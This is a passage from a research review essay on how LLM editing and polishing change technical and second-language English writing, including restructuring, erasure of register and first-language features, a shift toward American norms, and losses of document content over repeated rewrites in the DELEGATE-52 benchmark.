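Some of the structural changes damaged the essay. The student had distinguished selective feedback, which covers only a learner's most serious and frequent errors, from comprehensive feedback. One proofreader joined the two with "and which is", so selective feedback became comprehensive. Another left out comprehensive feedback.

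But 13 of Harwood's 14 proofreaders queried or commented on something, whereas the GPT-4o tool in August and colleagues' comparison flagged nothing. One proofreader only underlined a confusing sentence and explained in the interview that the writer should clarify it. Only one of the 14 had any formal training, so the study describes the informal market for student proofreading better than publishers' editing services.

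*Style as a Confound* (2026) gives a better idea of professional academic editing, drawing on 135,389 documents by non-native authors in more than 40 disciplines. Native-speaking editors at one company had edited the documents following 25 pages of guidelines. In a sample of 6,000, the median document received 196 edits, but the median change in length was only 6.5 words. The study concludes that the editors largely kept the structure, although reordering paragraphs would not change a document's length.

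### Rearranging longer texts

Experiments on longer texts have mostly used essays and abstracts. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked several open models to improve argumentative texts, including the self-driving-car essays that Abdulhai and colleagues used. They analysed a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 most closely. Its most common change to the essays, except in very short texts, was merging sentences. It did this 5.5 to 7.8 times per text in the self-driving-car essays, depending on the draft, and about three times per text in another set of student essays. It added or deleted a whole sentence less than once per text on average.

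The researchers also used a program that represents each text as a tree, in which each supporting point branches off the point it supports. In the longer texts, the trees became shallower. The number of sentences classified as premises (reasons given for a claim) fell by 2.5 to 8.9 per essay. Huber and Niklaus suggest that the model merged premises with claims, which would lower the count without removing any reasons. But when two reasons share a sentence, a reader may no longer see that each supports the claim independently. The classifiers make many errors, so these figures are rough.

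The larger structure mostly stayed the same. In a sample that the researchers read themselves, Llama kept the paragraph breaks and often added a heading to each paragraph. It sometimes turned loosely connected paragraphs into bullet points. This was an older model that had been asked to improve the argument, so a current model asked only to polish the text might change less.

Da Silva and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 90 computer science abstracts, half written by people and half by AI. In one test, they asked the models to improve 200 stretches of text that a person had also edited. The models often changed the surrounding text too. Telling them to change only a word, a phrase or a sentence helped, but they still made significantly more sentence-level changes than people had.

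In another test, the models edited complete abstracts, guided by a list of writing qualities. One was coherence, which the researchers measured by whether neighbouring sentences kept to similar topics and introduced new information late. Abstracts that started in the weaker half on a given quality rose from an average percentile of 27 to 47, but those in the stronger half for coherence dropped by about 14 points. This suggests that a writer with a well-organised abstract has little to gain from letting a model reorganise it. It doesn't prove that models specifically harm good abstracts, because texts chosen for extreme scores tend to move towards the average after any rewrite.

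One way to prevent reorganisation is to restrict a tool to edits within single sentences. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system built around such edits and acknowledges that they may not repair an argument whose points are in the wrong order.

### Where writers put the main point

Whether an order of argument is wrong depends partly on what readers expect. *New Directions in Contrastive Rhetoric* (Connor, 2002) reviews the first decades of contrastive rhetoric, the study of how writing differs between languages and cultures. The field began with Robert Kaplan, who analysed paragraphs in more than 600 English compositions by non-native writers in 1966. He claimed that English essays develop in a straight line, while writers of what he called "Oriental" languages approach a subject indirectly and reach the point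 at the end. He described writing in Semitic languages as a series of parallel clauses, and writing in Romance languages and Russian as full of digressions.

Some later studies did find differences in professional writing. Finnish researchers writing in English placed their main point later than native speakers did, used fewer connectives and wrote less about how their text was organised. In 1987, John Hinds proposed that writers in some languages have to spell out how their points fit together, while writers in Japanese leave more of this to the reader.

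If Finnish researchers tend to let readers infer how points are related, a model that adds "therefore" and "however" to their drafts states what they had left implicit. The result will probably be easier for English-speaking readers to follow. But each added connective specifies a relation between two points, and the author may not have intended that relation.

Later studies have given little support to Kaplan's account of Chinese. One study compared reports of the same news story in 14 newspapers from Hong Kong and mainland China, and found that stories in both Chinese and English sometimes began with the main point and sometimes built up to it. Another found that 20 Chinese sales letters were organized linearly. A third found that Chinese business letters did delay their requests, but attributed this to the relationship between writer and reader, not to the language.

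Critics also objected to the whole approach. Ruth Spack opposed labelling students by their first language, and Vivian Zamel opposed treating cultures as separate and predictable. Ryuko Kubota argued that the contrast between East and West made Western writing look superior. Connor replies that researchers in the field also consider schooling, discipline and genre, and that writers still need to know what their readers expect. Finnish scientists applying for European Union grants, for instance, had to learn an Anglo-American style of proposal. But the scientists judging the proposals came from many countries, so it was unclear whether a single English norm applied.

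A model therefore cannot tell from a late conclusion, or from the author's nationality, why the conclusion comes late. The author may be following a convention or may have planned the paragraph badly. The order may also be part of the argument, as in this invented draft:

> Plates without zinc corroded fastest. Temperature made no difference. The zinc probably explains the effect.

A model might move the last sentence, which states the conclusion, to the front: "The zinc probably explains the effect. Plates without zinc corroded fastest, and temperature made no difference." This version keeps every fact and the word "probably". It also gives readers the conclusion first, which is an improvement in an abstract or a report for a manager.

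But in the draft, the team arrived at the zinc explanation after looking at the results, while the rewrite can be read as saying that they set out to test it. The difference matters because an explanation found after the fact usually needs a new experiment to confirm it. None of the experiments described here measured how often models move a conclusion in this way, or whether they do it more often with text by second-language writers.

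### Clarity and the author's emphasis

Readers often prefer the restructured text. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from language-processing papers, using prompts from colleagues and students. The rewrites contained more adverbial clauses (such as clauses starting with "because" or "although") and fewer plain conjunctions, which the model often replaced with more complex connectives. Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 pairs of originals and rewrites. They tended to find the rewrites clearer (d = 0.38, a small to moderate effect) and slightly more exciting, but not significantly more trustworthy. In the study by Huber and Niklaus, two readers preferred the improved version of an argument 79% of the time.

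But these ratings do not measure whether a rewrite kept the author's meaning. "Changing the sea water slowed the corrosion" would probably be rated clearer than the engineer's two short sentences, because it leaves the reader less to work out. Miletić and Falk also report that the model often removed references, and a paragraph with fewer citations can be easier to read.

Rewriting probably improves clarity most when a draft is hard to follow, as drafts by people who find English difficult often are. But the wording of such a draft also gives a model the least evidence of how the author's ideas connect, so more of the connections in its rewrite are guesses.

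## Shifts toward the dominant register of English

A model that rewrites a clumsy paragraph may also change the author's style. A register is the variety of language conventional in a setting, such as formal Anglo-American academic prose or the English of Indian business letters. Several research groups suspect that models shift all writing towards the Anglo-American academic register.

Suppose two engineers report the same inspections (both drafts are invented):

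> Kindly note that we have inspected the plates each week.

> As we know, sea water attacks steel. So we looked at the plates every week.

A model might rewrite both sentences as "We inspected the plates weekly." This omits the first engineer's courtesy, which a technical report doesn't need, but it also omits the second engineer's reason for the inspections.

### How to test for a favoured register

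If models favour one register, texts by different authors should become more alike and move towards the writing of a particular group. To test whether texts become more alike, researchers measure a feature, such as the number of hedges per 1,000 words, in many authors' texts before and after editing. If the texts converge, the feature's standard deviation (how far texts typically lie from the average) falls.

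Testing the direction requires a sample of unedited writing by the group in question. Let a be the feature's average in the drafts, b its average in the rewrites and r its average in the group's own writing. The drafts have moved towards that group's norm if

|b − r| < |a − r|

Texts can converge on a style that no group of people uses, as the model-edited essays in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues did, so convergence alone is not enough to identify the norm. A model should write American academic English when instructed to, so its output in that case is weak evidence of its default.

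### Chinese students' essays in "elite" English

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *The Cost of Perfect English*, looked for convergence in second-language writing. They used 106 argumentative essays about part-time jobs or a smoking ban, written by university students from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan at the upper-intermediate B2 level. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen-2.5-Max each polished every essay. A program then counted hedges, boosters, rhetorical questions and engagement pronouns, such as "we" and "you", which address readers or include them in the discussion.

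The table gives the average number per 1,000 words, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Marker | Students' drafts | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Qwen-2.5-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 7.97 (8.62) | 8.68 (7.09) | 7.88 (5.83) | 3.98 (3.75) | 6.50 (6.35) |
| Boosters | 9.26 (7.26) | 8.59 (7.08) | 7.21 (5.12) | 4.91 (4.31) | 7.36 (6.80) |
| Engagement pronouns | 17.16 (22.86) | 2.72 (6.61) | 1.92 (5.58) | 4.55 (3.16) | 3.77 (8.10) |
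| Questions | 1.11 (2.44) | 0.83 (2.24) | 0.63 (1.56) | 0.17 (0.65) | 0.72 (1.96) |

All four models removed most of the engagement pronouns. Gemini also cut both hedges and boosters by roughly half, while DeepSeek added a few hedges.

In one essay, a student asked whether restaurants should ban smoking, noted that people hold different views, and wrote "I hate them who smoke at the restaurant". GPT-4o replaced the question with a statement that the issue "has sparked considerable debate" and called second-hand smoke "universally acknowledged as a severe health hazard". Liu and Zhu cite this as a case where the model kept the core meaning but erased the student's voice. But the student had said only that smoking harms everyone, so GPT-4o added the claim that everyone agrees. In another essay, "I feel it is not advisable" for a student to work part-time became "I do not generally advise" it,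 which sounds like an expert's recommendation.

Liu and Zhu's figures only partly support their conclusion that the models drastically narrowed the spread of every marker and forced the essays into a single Anglo-American norm. With GPT-4o, the standard deviation of hedges fell by about a third while the average hardly changed, which is good evidence of convergence. But the spread of boosters fell only from 7.26 to 7.08 with DeepSeek and to 6.80 with Qwen, and DeepSeek had little effect on the spread of questions.

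Engagement pronouns had the biggest fall in spread, partly because their average count dropped from 17 to 2. A count cannot go below zero, so its spread usually shrinks when its average falls that low. The standard deviation was 1.3 times the average in the drafts and between 2.1 and 2.9 times the average after editing by DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Qwen, so the essays' use of these pronouns became more varied relative to the average. Only Gemini reduced the relative spread. Liu and Zhu also describe the lost variety as regional, but they do not give separate figures for the three regions.

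The direction of the change is even less certain, because the study has no essays by native speakers for comparison. Its prompt also asked for a comprehensive polish that met the standards of "elite American/British academic discourse". Liu and Zhu defend this wording as close to what students request, but concede that it may have caused some of the effect. They recommend that future studies include a neutral prompt.

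All four models in the study are now well behind the best ones. Opinion essays also contain far more appeals to the reader than technical reports do, and a model cannot remove rhetorical questions from a report that has none. Engineers do use "we", often to say who did something, but the study's count does not separate that use from "we" meaning "all of us".

### Less variety, and fewer traces of a first language

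*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) used more neutral prompts and included technical writing. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 computer science texts from the preprint server arXiv and 1,000 Reddit posts, all from before ChatGPT. The study then compared how much a combined score for writing complexity varied from text to text.

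Across texts and models, the variance in complexity typically fell by 21% to 50%, meaning that the texts became more uniform. For the arXiv texts, the main results cover a request to rephrase and a request to correct syntax and grammar. The variance fell by 18% to 29% in five of the six combinations of model and request, but rose by 23% when Llama corrected syntax and grammar.

Published writing shows a similar trend. In about 80,000 computer science abstracts from 2018 to 2024, the variance was already falling before ChatGPT's release, and it fell almost three times as fast afterwards. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) suggests that neural machine translation, which began giving non-native researchers more fluent translations around 2016, may explain the earlier decline. Chatbots may therefore have sped up a convergence that other tools began.

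*The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a writer's first language can still be identified after their text is edited. The researchers took 450 short essays by learners of English, 50 for each of nine first languages, and masked names, places and foreign words that would have revealed the writer's first language. GPT-4o then guessed the first language from each original essay and from four edited versions.

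| Version of the essay | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% |
| Minimal edits by human experts | 85.1% |
| Minimal edits by a system trained for them | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to correct the grammar | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to paraphrase | 28.7% |

Guessing a writer's native language at random from nine options would be right 11% of the time. Correcting grammatical errors with minimal edits lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points, so the errors revealed surprisingly little. Most of the evidence was in correct but characteristic wording. For example, one Hindi speaker began several points with "As we know", which presents a claim as common knowledge. The phrase remained when the model was asked to correct grammar, but appeared less often when it was asked to paraphrase.

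The gap between the third and fourth rows is the most useful result for a writer who wants to keep a personal style. Both versions came from a request for correction, but the chat model went beyond correcting errors and removed far more of the writer's habits. A second classifier, based on a Qwen model, also did much worse on the paraphrases than on the originals. But the experiment does not show which norm replaced the lost traces. In unclear cases, GPT-4o often chose Spanish for the paraphrases, and the Qwen model often chose Chinese.

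### Do the texts become more American?

Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, tested for this shift in 5.65 million scientific articles from 2021 to 2024, each with at least one author based in a non-English-speaking country. They used embeddings to measure how similar each title and abstract were to those of purely American papers from the same field and year. They classed an article as AI-assisted if it contained at least one word, from a list of words chatbots favour, whose use in that field had at least quadrupled.

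Relative to other articles in the same journal and year, the AI-assisted articles became 0.15% more similar to the American ones in 2023 and 0.4% more similar in 2024, with 2022 as the baseline. The increase was largest for teams from a single country whose language is distant from English, and for lower-impact journals. It also appeared when the researchers compared the articles with American papers from 2021, so it does not depend on Americans' use of chatbots.

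This is the best evidence of a shift towards American English in technical writing, but the shift is tiny. Similarity averaged 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so a rise of 0.4% is about a tenth of a standard deviation. Embedding similarity also depends on subject matter. It fell in the life sciences in 2023, which the researchers attribute to the decline of COVID-19 research. Comparing articles within the same journal and year removes much of this problem, but authors who use chatbots may still choose somewhat different topics.

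Some differences between national groups remain after polishing. *Large language models reshape the language of science* compares abstracts by Chinese and American authors before and after GPT-4o polished them, and describes the differences in linguistic complexity between the two groups as persistent.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 60 Indian and 58 American participants. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and a request to a boss for leave. About half the participants received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept or ignore them.

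The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To find out which group had changed more, the researchers compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. The suggestions had a small effect on both groups, but they shifted Indian writers toward the Americans' unassisted style (d = 0.22) more than they shifted American writers toward the Indians' (d = 0.12).

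The researchers also trained two classifiers to tell Indian authors from American ones, one on texts written without suggestions and the other on texts written with them. The first was 90.6% accurate and the second 83.5%. For the emails to a boss, which contain few cultural references, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, little better than the 55% from always guessing "Indian". Grammar correction alone cannot explain why the two groups' writing became more alike, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

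Unlike polishing, autocomplete supplies content before the writer has expressed any. The model's first suggestion was always Christmas for a favourite festival and always pizza or sushi for a food. Indian participants also took more of their text from the model than Americans did (53% compared with 42%), which could explain some of the difference in direction. The result is a reason to expect a Western tilt in polishing, but the study did not measure polishing.

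### Email drafts can pull both ways

Writers are not especially drawn to American style when a model offers another style. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, studied 86 Japanese and 89 American employees, who each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote one email alone and could base one of the others on a direct AI draft and the other on an indirect AI draft with more apologies and polite phrasing. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words.

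Compared with the emails they had written alone, the Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer markers when they worked from the direct draft, and the Americans used 4.9 more when they worked from the indirect draft. Drafts closer to the writer's own style changed the count by about 0.5 or less.

In the study by Sakai and colleagues, people kept most of whichever draft they received. On average, at least 87% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so the emails ended up close to its style, and the writers who had started furthest from that style moved the most. This is a simpler explanation than the researchers' conclusion that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. The researchers had also chosen the drafts for maximum contrast. Among the drafts they considered, those from Japanese prompts were more indirect than those from English prompts, and GPT-5.5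 was more direct than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default register of a draft therefore depends partly on the model and on the language of the request.

### "Kindly revert"

English is an official or working language in India, Singapore and Nigeria, and each country has its own conventions for using it. A model may treat these as mistakes. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) collected 951 emails, social media posts and news texts in the three varieties of English, along with some American ones. Five small open models rewrote the texts, and a program checked whether 108 characteristic expressions remained.

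When asked to make the text more professional and grammatically correct, the models removed 71.5% of politeness markers, such as "kindly" and "Respected sir", 56.3% of grammatical features, such as "discuss about", and 37.1% of vocabulary items, such as "do the needful" (do what is necessary).

These rates need caution because they total 53.1% of the expressions, whereas the paper's headline figure is 10.3%. The lower figure seems to include texts that contained none of the expressions, although the paper states that these were excluded. The discrepancy does not affect the ranking, in which politeness markers are at the greatest risk. Asking the models to preserve cultural voice and regional expressions lowered the average erasure rate by 29%, so most of the erasure remained.

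Whether such an edit preserves the meaning depends on the model recognising the variety of English. In Indian English, "revert" can mean "reply". Suppose an engineer in Pune writes, "Kindly revert on the coating change by Friday". "Please reply about the coating change by Friday" would be a faithful edit, and it would help a British reader who might misunderstand the original. "Please reverse the coating change by Friday" would be equally fluent but could lead the reader to undo the work. In the study's example, the model correctly changed "revert back" to "respond".

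### Changes a reader can undo

A change of register matters more when it hides something readers need. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, treat polishing as a communication channel between a writer and a reader. They distinguish a shift, which a reader can learn to undo, from a collapse, which is irreversible for any reader.

If a model always changes "maybe" to "possibly" and "surely" to "certainly", a reader who knows this can still tell a doubtful author from a confident one. But if the model writes "reduces" for both "may reduce" and "reduces", the reader can't tell which author was doubtful, even knowing that a model edited both sentences.

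To separate the two, Chen and Chen trained a program to judge a quality of the original messages, such as how toxic they were. They tested it on polished messages, then trained a second program on polished messages and tested that too. Let r₀ be the correlation between the program's judgements and human ratings for the originals, r₁ the correlation for polished text, and r₂ the correlation for polished text after retraining. The share of the loss that an adapted reader recovers is

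(r₂ − r₁) / (r₀ − r₁)

For toxicity in messages polished by Llama 3.1 8B, the value fell from 0.830 to 0.345, and retraining raised it to 0.533, recovering 39% of the loss. For politeness, retraining recovered 54%. The unrecovered loss is an estimate of the collapse, since a better reader might recover more.

These were online comments and similar messages, where polishing often means deleting insults. The loss also varied greatly between models, and Qwen3-14B preserved at least 94% of every social signal. The distinction still applies to technical documents, although the percentages do not, and it affects how to read the earlier results. Uluslu and colleagues did not adapt their classifier to edited text, so some of the native-language traces it missed may still be there. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate classifier on AI-assisted texts, and it still did worse, which is better evidence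 that some of the differences had disappeared.

A single edit can change the register without losing anything the reader needs, as when "please" replaces "kindly" throughout a test report. Removing "as we know" from a paper, however, may hide which claims the author takes as established and which are new findings.

### Reasons to conform

Many writers polish a text because they want it to follow the shared conventions of its technical genre. Readers can work faster when they know where to find the method and how a standard expresses a requirement. These conventions belong to the genre as much as to any country. A German engineer may be glad to remove all traces of German from a manual that technicians in Brazil and Korea will use.

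Conforming can also protect authors from unfair judgements. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi et al., 2026) reviews evidence that language affects human peer reviewers. In one controlled experiment, the same scientific content received lower ratings when it was written in non-native-like English, but the experiment used only abstracts and the researchers called their evidence preliminary. An observational study of the journal *Stroke* found that submissions from non-English-speaking countries received lower priority scores and were less likely to be accepted, even after adjustment for other factors. Differences in the research itself could still explain some of that gap.

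Filimonovic and colleagues interpret convergence as a sign that language barriers are falling. They leave open whether this is real inclusion or a deeper dependence on one standard. They also cite research in which AI-text detectors wrongly flagged non-native writing more often than native writing, so non-native authors may face suspicion even if they avoid chatbots.

### What AI reviewers reward

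Some reviewers now use language models to help assess papers, so Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested whether the models share the human bias. They took 504 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, half of which had been accepted. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways: with features typical of native writing, with features typical of non-native writing, with more confidence, and with less. The "non-native" versions used a narrower range of words and sentence patterns but contained no deliberate errors. Six models then reviewed the papers with no information about who had written them.

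The table shows how many papers scored higher in the first version for each paper that scored higher in the second. A value of 1 means no preference.

| AI reviewer | Native vs non-native style | More vs less confident |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 VL | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

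None of the preferences for native or non-native style was statistically significant, but all six preferences for confidence were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious version.

The models could detect the difference between native and non-native style. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to give substantial weight to style, it favoured the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. It therefore seems to have given this difference little weight by default. But the "non-native" papers were all in correct, publishable English, so the experiment does not show how AI reviewers treat drafts with errors such as missing articles and false friends.

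The preference for confidence is harder to interpret. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, nine times the rate in the originals and more than a typical cautious author would use. Every reviewer model scored them lower than the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly higher, so heavy hedging lowered scores more consistently than extra confidence raised them. Macharla Vasu and colleagues treat the scientific content as unchanged, but a paper that claims less arguably has different content, and a reviewer could reasonably find it less significant.

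The AI reviewers in the study by Liao and colleagues preferred cautious paragraphs, but the caution in those paragraphs came from whole added sentences, while the cautious ICLR papers had "may" and "appears" scattered through them. An AI reviewer may reward a stated limitation and still mark down a hesitant tone.

These results give a second-language author whose English is already correct little reason to let a model replace plain words with more native-sounding ones, at least to please an AI reviewer. They do make it tempting to let the model delete hedges, which would raise the chance of a good score by overstating what the author knows.

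## Errors that build up over long documents and repeated rewriting

Most of the experiments so far had a model rewrite a sentence, a paragraph or a short essay once. A technical paper runs to thousands of words, and its author may polish it again after each round of comments. Length and repetition can both add errors. A model writing a long text may start to repeat itself or become incoherent, and a model rewriting a long text in one go may drop or compress parts of it. When an author sends a rewritten text back for another complete rewrite, the draft already contains any errors from the previous one.

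### Repetition and incoherence in long outputs

Repetition used to be a serious problem. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell into loops when a program always chose the most probable continuation. Each time a phrase recurred, the model gave another repetition a higher probability. Choosing each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, broke the loops but made the text incoherent. The model gives a little probability to thousands of unsuitable tokens, and in a long text some of them get chosen.

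Their remedy, nucleus sampling, also draws at random, but only from the smallest set V of most probable tokens for which

Σ P(token | text so far) ≥ p

where the sum runs over the tokens in V. Suppose that after "The coating slows" a model gives "corrosion" a probability of 60%, "rust" 25%, "oxidation" 10% and everything else 5% in total. With p = 0.9, the program draws from the first three words and ignores the rest.

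Loops seem to be much rarer now. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), Tan, Zhu and colleagues had nine newer models translate stories in pieces of about 2,000 words with random sampling switched off, a setting that made GPT-2 repeat itself. No translation was more than 20% longer than its source, and a model stuck in a loop would normally have produced far more text. Older models could still write too much in languages they handled less well. In *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025), GPT-3.5 tended to produce overlong translations in African languages other than Swahili. Polishing English probably carries less risk than either task, because the draft supplies the content throughout.

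### Missing passages in long rewrites

Omissions are a more current problem. Most of the evidence comes from translation, which, like polishing, should preserve everything in the source.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, had seven open models translate a Chinese novel into English in pieces of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. A program then matched sentences in the translation to sentences in the original and counted the unmatched ones, which had been either left out or invented. For most of the models, quality fell sharply at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and unmatched sentences explained much of the fall. At 4,000 tokens, EuroLLM wrote a summary instead of a translation, possibly in part because that was the most text it could generate in one reply. The largest Qwen model was much steadier and improved slightly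 up to 4,000 tokens.

Dividing a long document into smaller pieces helps. *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (2025) reports that when a small Llama model translated the ten longest documents of a standard test set, each in a single request, its translations were clearly shorter than human ones. The gap narrowed when the model worked segment by segment or over several turns of a conversation. Tan and colleagues also saw large omissions in inputs above 4,000 tokens, so they kept their pieces short. A typical biomedical paper of about 5,000 words exceeds that length, at more than 6,000 tokens.

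Some newer models still leave things out, but how often they do so varies greatly. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined English translations of texts in Pali, an ancient Indian language. Among the translations it flagged for high drift, the most common major error was omission or truncation, with 52 cases, nearly all from Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 made only nine major errors of any kind in that set.

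Editing a long text in one go can also make the model change very little instead. Tan and colleagues asked nine models to improve their own translations, either about a sentence at a time or about 2,000 words at a time. Six of the models changed less than 6% of the words in the longer pieces, compared with 18% to 32% on the first pass when they worked on single sentences. Karpo and Chernodub similarly found that Gemini left more sentences alone when it received many together. But GPT-5.2, the newest of the nine, changed about a quarter of the words either way, so an author cannot rely on a long input to limit how much a current model changes.

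Asking a model to check a long document for losses has a similar weakness. In *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025), models generally found fewer translation errors when they evaluated a whole document than when they evaluated each segment separately.

### DELEGATE-52: editing a document and reversing the edit

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives a long series of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python code. Each set has a main document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors, which are files on the same topic that the model does not need.

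Every edit is paired with a second instruction that reverses it, and the two steps form a round trip. In one example, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so nobody has to write a correct answer. Each step runs in a new session, where the model is given the current files but no record of earlier steps.

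For each field, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with the original, because general similarity scores tracked the damage poorly. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kg does not. If s is the original document and ŝ is the version after k interactions, or k/2 round trips, the reconstruction score is

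RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where sim runs from 0 (nothing preserved) to 1 (everything preserved). The results below are percentages.

Nineteen models each completed ten round trips (20 interactions) per set of documents. The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the calculated score a model would have reached if every round trip had preserved the same share as the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions | After 20, at a constant rate |
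|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | under 1 |

The three best models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. Early results were a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten. Python code was the exception to these losses, with 17 of the 19 models preserving at least 98% of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields.

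Newer models did much better than older ones. The final score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later, in March 2026. GPT-5.4 is now well behind the best models, so a current model would probably lose less, though we can't tell from these results how much less.

### Document size, extra files and tools

Longer documents degraded more. Laban and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.4 documents from five fields, cut to different sizes, without distractors. After 20 interactions, the score was 91.4 for documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 for documents of 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten.

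Distractors made little difference at first, but after 20 interactions the four GPT models in this test scored 3 to 8 points lower with them than without them. The equivalent for an author would be pasting in a paper's reviews, an old draft and a style guide when the model only needs the paper.

When the researchers gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, the final scores fell by another 6 points on average, though GPT-5.4 lost only 3. The tools let a model search and replace within a file without generating the rest of it again, but in many cases the models still generated whole files. They also processed two to five times as much text when using the tools.

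Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* cautions that the basic set-up used in the research does not represent commercial systems, which can add checks between steps. Even so, *DocOps*, a July 2026 benchmark for agents that edit documents, found that agents often made edits that looked right locally but damaged something else, such as a formula, a heading level or a bookmark. In a technical report, a broken bookmark could leave a cross-reference without a target.

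### Do the losses compound?

If each round trip kept 96.8% of what the previous one left, ten round trips would keep 0.968¹⁰, or about 72%. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 80.9%. All 19 models kept more than they would have at a constant rate of loss, so the later round trips did less damage, on average, than the first.

The average loss can slow down even if the rate for each document never changes, so a slowdown does not show that the models became more careful. Suppose half the documents survive every round trip intact and the other half keep 93.6% each time. The average is 96.8% after one round trip, as it was for Gemini, and about 76% after ten. If every document kept 96.8% each time, the average after ten would be about 72%.

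Repetition probably contributed as well. Most sets had fewer than ten possible edits, so some came up more than once, and repeating an edit does less harm than making a new one. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat a single edit and its reversal ten times, the score fell from 94 to 87, but it fell to 67 with a mixture of edits on the same documents.

The averages decline smoothly, but an individual document's score can drop suddenly. Most round trips did little or no damage, while a few lowered the score by 10 points or more, and these large failures accounted for at least 80% of each model's total loss. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of the runs had at least one such failure within 20 interactions. A few successful edits are therefore limited evidence that the next one will succeed.

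Although the losses slow down, GPT-5.4 was still losing content at the end of a longer test of 100 interactions, when its score was 58.7.

The type of damage changed as models improved. For the weakest models, missing content made up 70% to 73% of the loss. For the two Claude models, it made up 22% to 27%, and the rest was content that was still present but wrong. A writer can sometimes spot a deletion because the document is shorter, but can't spot altered content that way.

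### Why 25% is not a polishing error rate

The tasks in DELEGATE-52 require much more than polishing does. To split a ledger and put it back together, a model has to classify every entry, move it to another file and later return it to the right place. A model that polishes a report can leave the entries where they are and change a few words around them. In a separate test with GPT-5.2, tasks that involved splitting and merging or classifying scored lower than those that involved local changes to text, although the correlations were very weak (below 0.1).

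DELEGATE-52 also excludes polishing by design. An instruction such as "improve the writing style" can be carried out well in many ways and has no exact reverse, so it cannot form a round trip. Microsoft Research describes the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of whether users get what they want.

In another respect, the benchmark is more lenient than an author would be, because its programs compare only the parts of a document that they can recognise. Changes elsewhere do not lower the score. For example, a rewrite could turn "may reduce" into "reduces" without losing points if the program for that field does not check hedges. The 25% therefore cannot be treated even as an upper limit on how much meaning polishing might change.

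GPT-5.2 still did worse on documents made up mostly of ordinary prose than on repetitive, highly structured ones, with an effect size of about a quarter of a standard deviation. This should concern people who write reports.

### Translation and rephrasing chains

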